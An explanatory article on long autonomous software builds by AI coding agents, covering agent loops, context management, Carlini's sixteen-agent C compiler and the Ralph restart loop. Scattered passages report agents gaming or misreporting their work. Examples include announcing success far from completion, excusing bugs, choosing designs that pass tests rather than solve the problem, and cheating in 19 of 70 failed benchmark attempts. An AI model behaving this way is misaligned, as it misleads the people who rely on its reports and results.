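# Multi-hour autonomous builds of large software projects by AI agents

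## What an autonomous build is and what it runs on

An autonomous build is a run of hours, days or weeks in which AI agents write a whole software project without a person directing each step. An agent is a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it stops or something stops it. Since 2025, companies and researchers have set agents to build compilers, web browsers, games and business applications this way, using anywhere from one agent to hundreds at once. People still choose the project, write the instructions and set up the tests, but they skip the usual back-and-forth in which a programmer asks for a change, reads the result a few minutes later and asks for the next one.

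### The agent loop and the context window

A large language model (LLM) on its own only turns text into more text, so it can act on a computer only if a surrounding program runs the commands it writes. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*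 briefly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In coding agents, as Willison (2026) defines them, the tools compile, run or test the code the model has written, so each pass through the loop gives some evidence of whether the code works.

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and AI companies charge by the token. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Every file the agent opens and every error message it receives stays in the prompt and takes up space in the window.

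Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps the prompt is 400,000 tokens long, and the program has sent a total of about 80 million tokens, because each step resends the text of all the earlier ones. This total grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin explains that caching, which reuses the computation already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, makes the model's work grow roughly linearly instead. Caching does not enlarge the context window, though.

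*Building an internal agent*, a set of engineering notes, gives the context window of one OpenAI model as 1,047,576 tokens and warns that long jobs can exhaust even that. In *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, 2026), a benchmark of 20 project-scale software tasks, the average attempt used 31 million tokens and the longest used 877 million. Such totals usually count text again each time the program re-sends it. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and nothing is ever cleared, the prompt grows to about 250,000 tokens in a 31-million-token attempt and to about 1.3 million in an 877-million-token attempt, which would exceed the OpenAI model's window.

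A model's recall can decline even before its context window is full. Anthropic's guide uses the term "context rot" for the way a model recalls any one piece of information less accurately as the window contains more tokens. Part of the explanation is that the transformer, the design behind current language models, relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual and differs between models, but Anthropic found it in all of them and expects it to affect larger windows too.

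*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared ways of managing context across four models and several window sizes. Managing context helped more as the window shrank, and most of the benefit came from preventing runs from failing because they hit the context limit. This suggests that lack of room does more damage than poor recall. But the tasks came from SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consist of separate, bounded jobs, and poor recall may matter more in a project that lasts for days.

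### Compaction, sessions and the harness

The usual remedy for a full window is compaction, in which the program replaces the earlier text with a summary and the agent carries on from there. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself. It keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops old command output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can leave out a small fact whose importance only shows later. Wang got the best efficiency by first deleting old material according to simple rules and then summarising. Keeping the deleted material where the agent could fetch it made no difference to accuracy, and the models rarely fetched it.

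The alternative is to end the session and start another. A session is one run of an agent, from an empty context window to its end, and nothing carries over from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Anything the next session needs must therefore be saved in a file. In Anthropic's version of this method, as described in AI Engineer (2026), the first session turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, which every later session begins by reading, and a start-up script. Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a list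 in ordinary text markup.

Whether compaction or fresh sessions work better has depended on the model. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Fresh sessions fixed this, but compaction did not. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not have this problem, so Rajasekaran ran whole builds as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread.

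All of this management is the job of the harness, the program around the model that starts sessions, supplies prompts and tools, and collects results. A build's success depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness makes a large difference. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares four open-source harnesses and says that putting the same model in each makes "four completely different agents". *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) added an outer program that took three existing pairs of harness and model through repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing. After three rounds, scores were on average 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of the same harnesses by themselves.

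According to Anthropic, a better model can also make components of a harness useless, because each component rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. Wang's results fit this account, since an explicit planning step made weaker models more accurate but mainly saved money with stronger ones.

### The software around the agents

Accounts of these builds all use some common software engineering terms. A repository contains a project's files and the history of their changes, which most projects keep with a program called Git. A commit is one recorded change in that history, usually with a one-line description, and programmers can return to any earlier commit if a later one causes problems. A merge combines changes that different people or agents made separately. If two of them changed the same lines, someone has to decide which version to keep. A regression occurs when a change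 breaks something that used to work. Continuous integration, or CI, automatically builds and tests each change and can block one that fails.

A compiler translates source code written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor can execute. A browser engine reads the code of a web page, works out where the text and images belong, and draws the page on the screen.

The repository also serves as an agent's memory, since it outlasts every session. In a new session, the agent can read the recent commits to find out what changed in earlier ones.

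### The working parts of a build

Builds differ widely in their details, but they have the same five parts: a goal, a loop, a way to divide the work, a source of correction and a stopping rule.

The goal is given as text and can be short. Rajasekaran asked in one sentence for a program for making retro video games, and a planning agent expanded this into a specification with 16 features. Without the planner, the coding agent started immediately and built a smaller application.

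The loop starts the next piece of work when the last one ends. Carlini's February 2026 post, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, shows its simplest form, a script of a few lines that runs forever and opens a new Claude session whenever the previous one closes.

The work can be divided into features built one after another, or split among many agents working in parallel. Parallel agents need a way to avoid taking each other's tasks. In Carlini's build, an agent claimed a task by placing a small text file in a shared folder. At Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, planning agents wrote out the tasks and worker agents did them.

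The source of correction, which shows the agents when they are wrong, may be a set of tests, an existing program whose output the new one has to match, or a second agent that inspects the work. Carlini spent most of his effort on this part, reasoning that an agent will solve the wrong problem if the check is faulty. Agents are poor judges of their own output. Rajasekaran found that they praised work that a person could see was mediocre, so he gave the judging to a separate agent that clicked through the running application as a user would. He had to rewrite that agent's instructions several times before it stopped excusing the bugs it found.

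An autonomous build also needs a rule for when to stop. By default, the loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool call, which in practice means when the model declares the job done. This rule is unreliable for a large project. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an early attempt to build a browser with one agent, in which the model often stopped and announced success when it was nowhere near finished. Carlini's script took the decision away from the model by looping forever. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that Cursor for a time used a judge, an agent that decided after each round whether to run another. A limit on time or money can also end the loop.

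Suppose an agent is a few days into building a C compiler. The harness opens a session with the standing instructions, and the agent reads the progress file, which lists 212 failing tests. It picks one that concerns the `switch` statement, which chooses among several branches. It compiles and runs the test program, which prints 1 instead of 3. Using a text search, the agent finds the part of the compiler that translates `switch` and sees that it ends every branch with a jump past the whole statement. In C, execution should continue into the next branch unless the programmer has written `break`. The agent removes the jump, makes `break` perform it instead, and rebuilds the compiler, and the test passes.

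The agent then runs a tenth of the full test suite, and a test that passed the day before now fails. In a branch that contains a loop, `break` leaves the entire `switch` statement when it should leave only the loop. The agent fixes this regression with two more edits. It commits the change, merges the commits other agents have made since, tests again and sends the result to the shared repository, where CI runs the whole suite. The agent then removes the test from the progress file and writes a closing message with no tool call. The session ends and the harness opens another. If a cycle like this takes twenty minutes, an agent completes about a thousand of them in two weeks.

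### Why compilers, browsers and clones

The same few kinds of project recur because they are large enough to strain a model, well specified, and easy to check. Lin chose a browser because it was complex enough to expose the limits of the best models and had many subsystems that needed to work together. Public standards define the C language and how a browser should handle a web page, so nobody has to explain the requirements to the agents as they work. A compiler can be checked by testing whether the programs it produces give the right output, and test suites for C compilers already exist.

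A clone of a known program has a similar advantage, because the original defines how the copy should behave. SWE-Marathon includes clones of complete web applications and grades them partly with fixed tests and partly with an agent that operates the finished application in a browser.

A fixed project is also useful for comparing models. Carlini gave the compiler task to successive Claude 4 models and watched how far each got.

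These advantages bias the evidence, because much commercial software starts from a vague idea and has no standard or original to match. The builder then also has to create a way to check the result, as Rajasekaran did when he wrote grading criteria for visual design.

### From hours to weeks

Reported run lengths grew from hours to weeks in less than a year. In May 2025 the figure for Claude Opus 4 was seven hours (Fortune, 2025). On 29 September 2025 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* gave a figure of "more than 30 hours" for the new model on complex, multi-step tasks. The announcement names no task, but Fortune, citing the company, wrote that the model had spent the time building an entire application. In January 2026 Cursor's agents worked on a browser for a week, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Lin also describes a rewrite of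 part of Cursor's own code that took more than three weeks. Carlini's compiler followed in February after two weeks of work. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude spent 11 days turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The same month Hu reported a run of several days and more than 70 rounds that produced a playable shooting game.

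These figures are not directly comparable. The 30 hours describe one model keeping to its task, while the browser and the compiler came from many agents whose harness kept starting new sessions, which it can do for as long as someone pays. Run length also differs from a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent can spend a week on something that a good programmer would finish in a day.

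## How sixteen agents built a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini, who works on Anthropic's Safeguards team, ran sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks to build a C compiler, and announced the result on 5 February 2026. The build is useful to follow from beginning to end because he described his method and its failures, and Anthropic published the code with its whole history.

### The goal and the design

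Carlini asked for a compiler, written from scratch in Rust, that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It had to optimise the programs it compiled, use no outside code and be compatible with GCC, the free compiler that most people use to build Linux. It also had to support several back ends, each producing instructions for one kind of processor.

Carlini fixed only a few points of the design. One was that the intermediate representation, the form in which a compiler holds a program between reading the C source and writing machine instructions, should use static single assignment (SSA). He left the details to the agents. In SSA, each variable receives a value only once, so the C statements `x = 1; x = x + 2;` become something like `x1 = 1; x2 = x1 + 2;`. This makes it clear which value each step uses, and the compiler can optimise the code in several rounds without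 mixing up old and new values. An intermediate representation also saves work when there are several back ends, because the compiler translates C into it once and each back end only has to translate from there to its own processor's instructions.

He chose the kernel because he wanted a task at the edge of what the model could do. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

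### Sixteen containers and one repository

Each agent ran in its own Docker container, an isolated environment that works like a separate computer, with no internet access. This was a sensible precaution, since Carlini let Claude run any command without asking for permission. Inside the container, Carlini's endless restart loop began every session with the same prompt. It contained a description of the problem and instructions for Claude to break it into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. One agent accidentally stopped its own loop with a command that killed every copy of the program running the script.

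The containers shared one Git repository. Each agent copied it, worked on the copy and sent its changes back. To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a folder called `current_tasks`. Suppose agents A and B both decide to write the code that reads `if` statements. Each creates a file named `parse_if_statement.txt` and tries to send it to the shared repository. A's commit arrives first and is accepted. Git then rejects B's because B's copy is out of date. B fetches the latest version, finds A's file and picks another task. When A has finished and sent its changes, it deletes the file. Conflicting edits were frequent, but the agents resolved them without help.

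No agent directed the others, and they could communicate only through the repository. Each one usually took whatever problem looked most obvious next. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a running list of failed fixes, which a later session could read.

Carlini gave some agents special roles. Language models often write functions that a project already contains, so one agent looked for duplicate code and merged it. Another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the speed of the compiled programs. One agent criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the code, and another maintained the documentation.

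### Steering by tests

Nobody directed the agents, so they had to rely on the tests to work out what to do next. Carlini looked for good compiler test suites and wrote scripts that built open-source programs and checked the results. He then watched what Claude got wrong and wrote new tests for those mistakes.

He also changed how the tests reported results because an agent, unlike a person, can't skim long output and has to take all of it into its context window. His harness printed a few lines at most and saved the rest in log files. It put each error on a single line beginning with ERROR, so that an agent could find it with a text search. It also computed the summary statistics in advance.

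Claude cannot tell how much time has passed, and left alone it would spend hours running tests. Carlini therefore added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same from run to run, so a test that had passed before and now failed meant a regression. If the samples are drawn independently, sixteen agents running 10% each cover about 81% of the suite (1 − 0.9¹⁶). At 1% each they cover only about 15%, and catching a regression in the remaining tests takes a full run.

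An agent could spend a long time at the start of each session working out the state of a large project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed README and progress files and update them often.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini added a strict CI gate.

### Why the kernel stopped parallel work

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project, such as the SQLite database or the Lua programming language.

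The agents could not divide up work on the Linux kernel this way, because compiling it was in effect one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it in its own way and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

Carlini got round this by building kernels with some files compiled by GCC and the rest by the new compiler. This is possible because a compiler turns each C file into a separate object file of machine code, and a program called a linker then joins the object files. Object files from two compilers work together if both compilers follow the same conventions for passing values and arranging data. GCC was already known to compile Linux correctly, so if a mixed kernel failed, the fault almost certainly lay in the files from the new compiler.

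Carlini's new harness split the kernel's files at random, compiling most with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the location of the bug.

For example, a kernel might have 1,024 files, of which the new compiler gets only file 700 wrong. In the first round, the new compiler handles files 1 to 512 and GCC handles the rest. The kernel works, so the bad file must be somewhere from 513 to 1,024. In the second round, the new compiler handles files 513 to 768 and GCC handles all the others. The kernel crashes, so the bad file must be one of those 256. Each round halves the number of possible files, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten rounds leave exactly one. Trying the files one at a time could take a thousand rounds.

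The real kernel is not much harder to search. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of the finished compiler, used a configuration of Linux 6.9 with 2,844 C files, which would take at most twelve rounds to search. A full build with GCC took 73 minutes on the test machine, but a search can reuse object files from earlier rounds and only needs to link and boot each new mixture.

Choosing files at random gave the agents separate work. Suppose the new compiler gets 32 of the 1,024 files wrong. If it compiles the whole kernel, every agent sees the same failure first. If each agent uses it for only 32 random files and GCC for the rest, an agent will have one bad file on average, usually a different one from the other agents. The agents could therefore fix different bugs in different files at the same time, and they continued until the new compiler could handle every file.

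Halving works only if a bad file causes a failure by itself. Carlini found pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. For example, code in one file might leave stray bits in the unused half of a register (a small, fast storage slot in the processor) when it calls a function in the other file, and that function might read the whole register. Compiling either file with GCC would prevent this failure, because GCC's code would clear the unused half before the call or ignore it afterwards.

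Carlini looked for such pairs with delta debugging, a family of methods for reducing a failure to the smallest set of causes. Suppose the pair is files 100 and 900. The kernel works when the new compiler handles only files 1 to 512 or only files 513 to 1,024, but it crashes when the new compiler handles all of them, so the failure must need one file from each half. The search keeps the whole upper half on the new compiler and repeatedly halves the lower half, which identifies file 100 after nine rounds. It then keeps file 100 on the new compiler and repeatedly halves the upper half, which identifies file 900 after another nine.

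### What Carlini did by hand

According to *CCC vs GCC*, Claude wrote all of the compiler's code, but Carlini devised the prompt, the loop, the tests, the special roles, the CI gate and the comparison with GCC. He added the last two during the run, after the agents ran into problems they were not solving by themselves.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes a critic who said that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests and finding workarounds whenever all sixteen agents got stuck. Carlini's own account supports the criticism. Somebody had to notice that the agents were all working on the same bug and know how to separate them, even though he did not direct them bug by bug. He does not say how many hours he spent.

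### What the run produced

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions in the two weeks. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000. In an average session, an agent read about a million tokens and wrote about 70,000, at a cost of about $10. If all sixteen agents ran day and night, the average session lasted a little under three hours.

The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines, so the agents wrote about 1,400 tokens for each line of the final code. Since a line of code rarely takes more than a few dozen tokens, most of the output must have gone into commands, notes, reasoning and code that the agents later replaced.

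Carlini reports that the compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86 processors (used in most PCs and servers), ARM processors (used in most phones) and the newer RISC-V processors. It also compiles the game Doom and several large open-source programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the video tool FFmpeg. It passes about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite of deliberately awkward C programs.

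In the Hacker News discussion *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, started by modeless, an engineer posting as ndesaulniers described spending nearly a decade at Google getting Clang, another major compiler, to build Linux. The agents' job was different, because part of the Clang effort went into changing the kernel so that compilers other than GCC could handle it. Every later compiler benefits from those changes. When some admirers compared the two weeks with GCC's 37 years of development, Steve Sinofsky, quoted by InfoQ, replied that GCC already worked in 1987 for the C language of the time and spent the following decades keeping up with new language features, processors and optimisation techniques.

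### Stated limits and outside tests

The compiler still needs GCC for one stage of building Linux on x86. These processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and the first part of the kernel has to run in it. Claude could only produce code for this mode by adding prefix bytes to 32-bit instructions. The prefixes lengthened the code to more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler passes this stage to GCC. ARM and RISC-V do not need the workaround.

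At the time of the announcement, the agents had only begun writing a linker and an assembler, which turns the compiler's text output into machine code. Both were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. He tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features.

The project's unfinished assembler and linker probably explain conflicting results on the kernel. Three days after the announcement, *CCC vs GCC* compiled all 2,844 C files of the x86 kernel without error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. The errors came from faulty entries in the object files, of the kind that an assembler writes. Carlini had used GCC's assembler and linker for his demonstration, but by the time of this test the repository included the project's own.

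Carlini also acknowledges that the compiled programs are slow. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC with all optimisations off. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) illustrates the cause with a function that adds two numbers. The numbers arrive in registers, but the new compiler's code copies both to memory and loads them back before adding them. GCC's code, at the highest optimisation setting, adds them directly with one instruction. The comparison's small test programs, which covered features including macros, memory layout and floating-point arithmetic, still gave the same output under both compilers.

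The effect on a real program can be far larger. In *CCC vs GCC*, a copy of SQLite built with the new compiler gave correct answers but took 2 hours and 6 minutes to finish a 42-operation benchmark, while a copy built with GCC without optimisation took 10 seconds. One query, which searched for rows of one table that were missing from another, used 7,432 of the slow copy's 7,518 seconds of processor time. The rest of the benchmark took about nine times as long as with GCC.

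*CCC vs GCC* also blames the constant copying to and from memory for the slow query, reasoning that a small delay adds up over a billion steps. But if every step takes four times as long, the whole query takes only four times as long, however many steps it has. GCC's copy also finished the query in 0.047 seconds, which is far too short for a billion steps, so the two copies were evidently doing different amounts of work. This suggests that the new compiler mistranslated something in SQLite in a way that left the answers correct but made the program use a much slower method.

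### The "hello world" complaint

Within hours of the release, someone opened the public repository's first issue, titled "Hello world does not compile". The README's example, a program that prints one line of text, failed on new installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The issue drew more than 200 comments, many of them jokes.

The cause was a small omission in a list of folders. A C program that prints text normally includes the header `stdio.h`, which in turn includes `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`. These two come with the compiler rather than the operating system's C library, and Claude's compiler looked for them in the folders of an installed copy of GCC. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) explained that the agents had listed the folders for GCC versions 10 to 14, while the newest Linux systems came with version 15 or later. The kernel has its own headers, so compiling it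 did not depend on this list, and the machines that ran the other tests presumably had one of the older versions.

Figitaki proposed adding versions 15 and 16 to the list, and also mentioned a more lasting solution, which was to query GCC for the location of its headers. Other users soon pointed out systems on which the longer list would still fail. In *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler engineer Lattner (2026) saw a similar pattern in several design choices, which looked to him like attempts to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem.

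### Similar tasks with newer models

Other groups have since given newer models similar tasks, though none repeats Carlini's exactly. Desai's *SWE-Marathon* benchmark includes one based on Carlini's post. The agent has to write a C compiler in Rust for x86-64 processors, and may use GCC only to assemble and link. It can see more than 780 tests while it works. The final grading compares the compiler's behaviour with GCC's on about 900 programs, some of them hidden. The compiler does not have to build a kernel, and the benchmark's time limits range from two to ten hours.

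In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 778 of the 780 visible tests near the end of its time, then submitted the compiler and scored zero. The benchmark accepts only a perfect result, so a compiler with Carlini's 99% pass rate would also have scored zero. One agent getting this far within hours suggests that the test-suite stage had become much easier since February, though it was still far from routine. Desai classified 70 failed attempts at this task, of which 30 ran out of time and 19 involved cheating.

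In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a C compiler in Rust with a much cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Unlike Carlini, they used a hierarchy in which manager agents divided the project by folder, assigned the pieces to other agents and reviewed the code before accepting it. The run took 123 hours and 1,019 sessions and produced about 220,000 lines of Rust, more than twice as many as Carlini's agents wrote.

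That compiler passed all 220 cases in one public C test suite and 32 of the 36 that Huang and colleagues tried from another. They also tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs. An early version of the compiler handled 61 of 100 such programs correctly, failed to compile 29 and mistranslated six. After repairs, 93 passed, and the other seven timed out, as they also did under Clang.

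The run's tokens cost $44.38, about 1/450 of what Carlini spent. Much of the difference is because the model was less expensive, but the target was also easier. The compiler produces code only for 32-bit and 64-bit x86 processors, and the largest program in its reported tests was SQLite. The four cases it failed involved GNU extensions, which are additions to standard C. The compiler limits support for these extensions by design, and the Linux kernel uses them throughout.

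## Restarting an agent on one fixed prompt

Programmers call the restart loop that Carlini used a Ralph loop, after Ralph Wiggum, the slow-witted but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. The name comes from the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who made the technique popular in 2025. In July of that year Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduced it to one line of Bash, a common command language:

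```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line sends the contents of a prompt file to Claude Code, waits for the session to end and does the same again, forever.

### The loop as an algorithm

Most of the method is in the prompt file. With the steps that Huntley's prompt asks for, the loop looks like this:

```
repeat forever:
    open a session with an empty context window
    give it PROMPT.md, the same text as last time
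    the agent then:
        reads the specifications, the plan and the build notes
        picks the most important unfinished item
        searches the code in case the item already exists
        writes the code and runs the tests for it
        updates the plan and the build notes
        commits everything to Git
    discard the context
```

The specifications describe what the program should do, with one file per topic. Huntley discussed his requirements with the model at length before asking it to write the specifications. The plan, `fix_plan.md`, is a prioritized to-do list, and `AGENT.md` briefly explains how to build and run the project.

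Before a session ends, the agent removes finished items from the plan and adds any bugs it noticed, including those unrelated to its current task. If it needed several attempts to find the right command, it records that command in `AGENT.md`. When the project builds and passes its tests, the agent adds a Git tag, a label that makes a working version easy to find again. Huntley has the agent write down why each test exists, because if the test fails in a later session, the agent must decide whether to fix the code or delete the test.

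Session *k* + 1 starts with only the fixed prompt *P* and the files *Fₖ* left by session *k*, and it produces the files *Fₖ₊₁ = Agent(P, Fₖ)*.

Huntley keeps only the files between sessions because he noticed that the quality of Claude 3.7's work fell at around 150,000 tokens, although its advertised context window was 200,000. He therefore allows one item per session, and admits that rereading the specifications each time is wasteful.

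Restarting wastes few tokens compared with the number a long session uses. If the opening files take up 30,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, a session of 100 steps sends the model about 8 million tokens in total, and ten such sessions send 80 million. One session of 1,000 steps sends about 530 million (before any saving from caching), and its prompt grows to more than a million tokens.

A restart also removes mistaken conclusions from the agent's context. If an agent wrongly decides that a bug is in the parser, that conclusion stays in its context at every later step, whereas a new session starts with only the code and the failing test.

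### Huntley's programming language

Huntley used the loop to build Cursed, a programming language. In *i ran Claude in a loop for three months*, he explained that he had asked for a language like Google's Go, but with its keywords replaced by Gen Z slang, so that `if` becomes `ready` and `return` becomes `damn`. Huntley considered the project a hard test because the language was not in the model's training data. Willison (2025) linked to the announcement on 9 September 2025.

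After three months of looping, Cursed had a compiler that could produce programs for macOS, Linux and Windows. It also had half-finished extensions for three code editors and a standard library that Huntley called "wild and incomplete". His sample program uses `struct` and `null`, but his table of keywords lists `squad` and `nah` instead. Either the compiler accepts both forms or nobody had settled the language's definition.

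Dex (2026) writes in *A Brief History of Ralph* that the loop built the compiler three times, in C, then Rust, then Zig. He also says Cursed has a compiler written in Cursed itself, but Huntley's announcement lists that as work still to do. As of January 2026, the code index Ecosyste.ms dated the repository's last change to 16 November 2025. It gives the repository's size as 434 MB, though much of that may be temporary files and compiled programs, since Huntley had described the repository in July as full of them.

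Huntley reused the same prompt from one session to the next but edited it over time. When he saw a bad habit in the agent's output, he added an instruction to correct it. In one, he threatened to yell at the model if it wrote placeholder code. In the July version, he asked for ten items per session instead of one and let the agent use up to 500 subagents, temporary helpers with their own context windows. Huntley insisted that the method needs an experienced engineer. He expected it to complete about 90% of a new project and said he would never use it on existing code.

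In *everything is a ralph loop* (January 2026), Huntley still recommended one task per loop and suggested that people watch the loop or pause it between tasks to learn from its failures.

### How the loop goes wrong

The agent repeats work because it has no memory of earlier runs. It looks for existing code with a text search, and if the search misses the code, the agent concludes that the feature is absent and builds it again. Huntley told the agent not to assume that anything was missing, but he still considered this repetition the method's weakest point.

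The notes can also be wrong. In his planning prompt, Huntley warns the agent that `fix_plan.md` may be incorrect and tells it to rebuild the file by comparing the code with the specifications. He also threw the plan away often. Cursor's agents had to rewrite their notes regularly for a similar reason. A mistake in the specifications does more harm, because the agent reads it afresh in every session and treats it as a requirement. One of Huntley's files gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, and he noticed only after a month. Dex once had one loop write specifications from half a page of notes and another build the program. He didn't read the specifications or the code at the time, and the result was poor. When he later read the specifications, they were nothing like what he wanted.

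A loop that runs too long adds things nobody asked for. Huntley calls this "overbaking", and Dex gives the example of a project that ended up with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The Bash line has no stopping condition, so a person has to notice when the useful work is done. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends giving a loop named end states, so that running out of budget never counts as success: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget.

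Dex had better luck with a narrower goal. He spent an hour writing coding standards, half of it with an engineer, then ran a loop to make a web application's code follow them. After six hours the agent reported that it had finished (a claim that agents often make too early), and Dex stopped the loop. His colleagues mostly liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other people's changes, and they never merged it. He now runs such loops for a single session each night, which produces a change small enough to merge.

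The loop cannot repair some failures on its own. Huntley sometimes woke up to code that did not compile and had to choose between returning to an earlier commit and writing new prompts to rescue it. At one point the list of compilation errors alone filled Claude's context window, so every new session would have had no room to work. He gave the list to Google's Gemini, which wrote a repair plan for the loop to follow.

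### Restarting, compacting or delegating

A build can also continue by compacting the agent's context, or by having one long-lived agent delegate work to short-lived ones. Suppose an agent has spent two hours debugging a crash. It has ruled out two causes and noticed in passing that a date function ignores leap years.

After a restart, the next session has only what the agent wrote down, so it may investigate the same two causes again. With compaction, the summary will probably include the two causes, since they concern the current task, but it may omit the leap years. Any false belief in the summary also carries over. With delegation, the lead agent receives a report from the worker that dealt with the crash. The lead's context window still fills up, but more slowly because it never sees the details. However, it has to rely on the report, and it learns about the leap years only if the worker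 mentions them.

Anthropic's Ralph plugin, released in December 2025, kept a single session running by blocking it from exiting. Dex objected that the method is meant to put small pieces of work into separate context windows, and that running forever is incidental.

Some evidence suggests that compaction helps when it happens at the right moment. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained a coding model to request compaction itself, for example after finding the cause of a bug and before starting on the fix. When the experimenters ignored those requests, the same model passed fewer tasks. Few coding agents check the summary that compaction produces. Among those whose source code *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined, only Gemini CLI did.

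Most programmers rarely depend on compaction. *TraceLab* (2026) found that it occurred in 9.7% of real coding sessions, an average of 3.7 times in each of those. A build that lasts for weeks depends on it far more. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) is a first-hand account of using an agent to turn mathematics into computer-checkable proofs. Its author found the results of compaction unpredictable, and twice the session could not continue. The usual advice was to start a new session from a progress file, but he did not want to lose what the agent had learned, so he replaced the session's record with a copy saved on 18 December. By the second reset, on 2 January, that copy was two weeks out of date.

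No study yet compares the three methods under equal conditions. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 112 long programming tasks in which later parts depend on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 17% of them in one run and 25% when fresh sessions could continue from the files it left. The fresh sessions also gave it more time to work, so the gain does not show that clearing the earlier context helped.

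Li and colleagues then ran four kinds of loop. A Ralph loop completed 7.8% of its tasks, two modes that pursue a goal within a session completed 18% and 21%, and a system that delegates to workers completed 24%. The names of the runs suggest that each used a different model, and the delegating system probably had the newest. But the Ralph loop used Opus 4.7, which had done better in a single run of Claude Code, so something other than the model probably lowered its score.

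### Genesis: a lasting project and short-lived agents

Huang and colleagues designed EvoX Genesis, the system behind the $44 compiler, so that knowledge about the project persists when agents are replaced. Each agent starts from an accepted version of the repository and is responsible for one folder. Its prompt includes the `CONTEXT.md` files from that folder and every folder above it. Each file records what the code in its folder must do and how that code connects to the rest of the project.

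The agent works in a separate copy of the project, and later agents inherit its changes only if its manager accepts them. A plain Ralph loop has no such review, so each session inherits the previous one's mistakes. In one case, an agent accidentally committed a 74,107-line file, and its manager removed it three seconds later.

The design mixes all three methods. Agents delegate to other agents, most finish quickly (the median session took under 13 minutes), and agents compact their context when it reaches 150,000 tokens. Over the 123 hours, up to 29 sessions ran at once, and the project grew to 248,989 lines, including documentation and tests. The model processed 4.2 billion tokens. Caching covered 97% of the input, which partly explains the low bill.

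About 92% of the sessions that Huang and colleagues could trace contributed a commit to the final history. A commit stays in the history even after later commits replace its code, so this figure does not show how much of the work survived.

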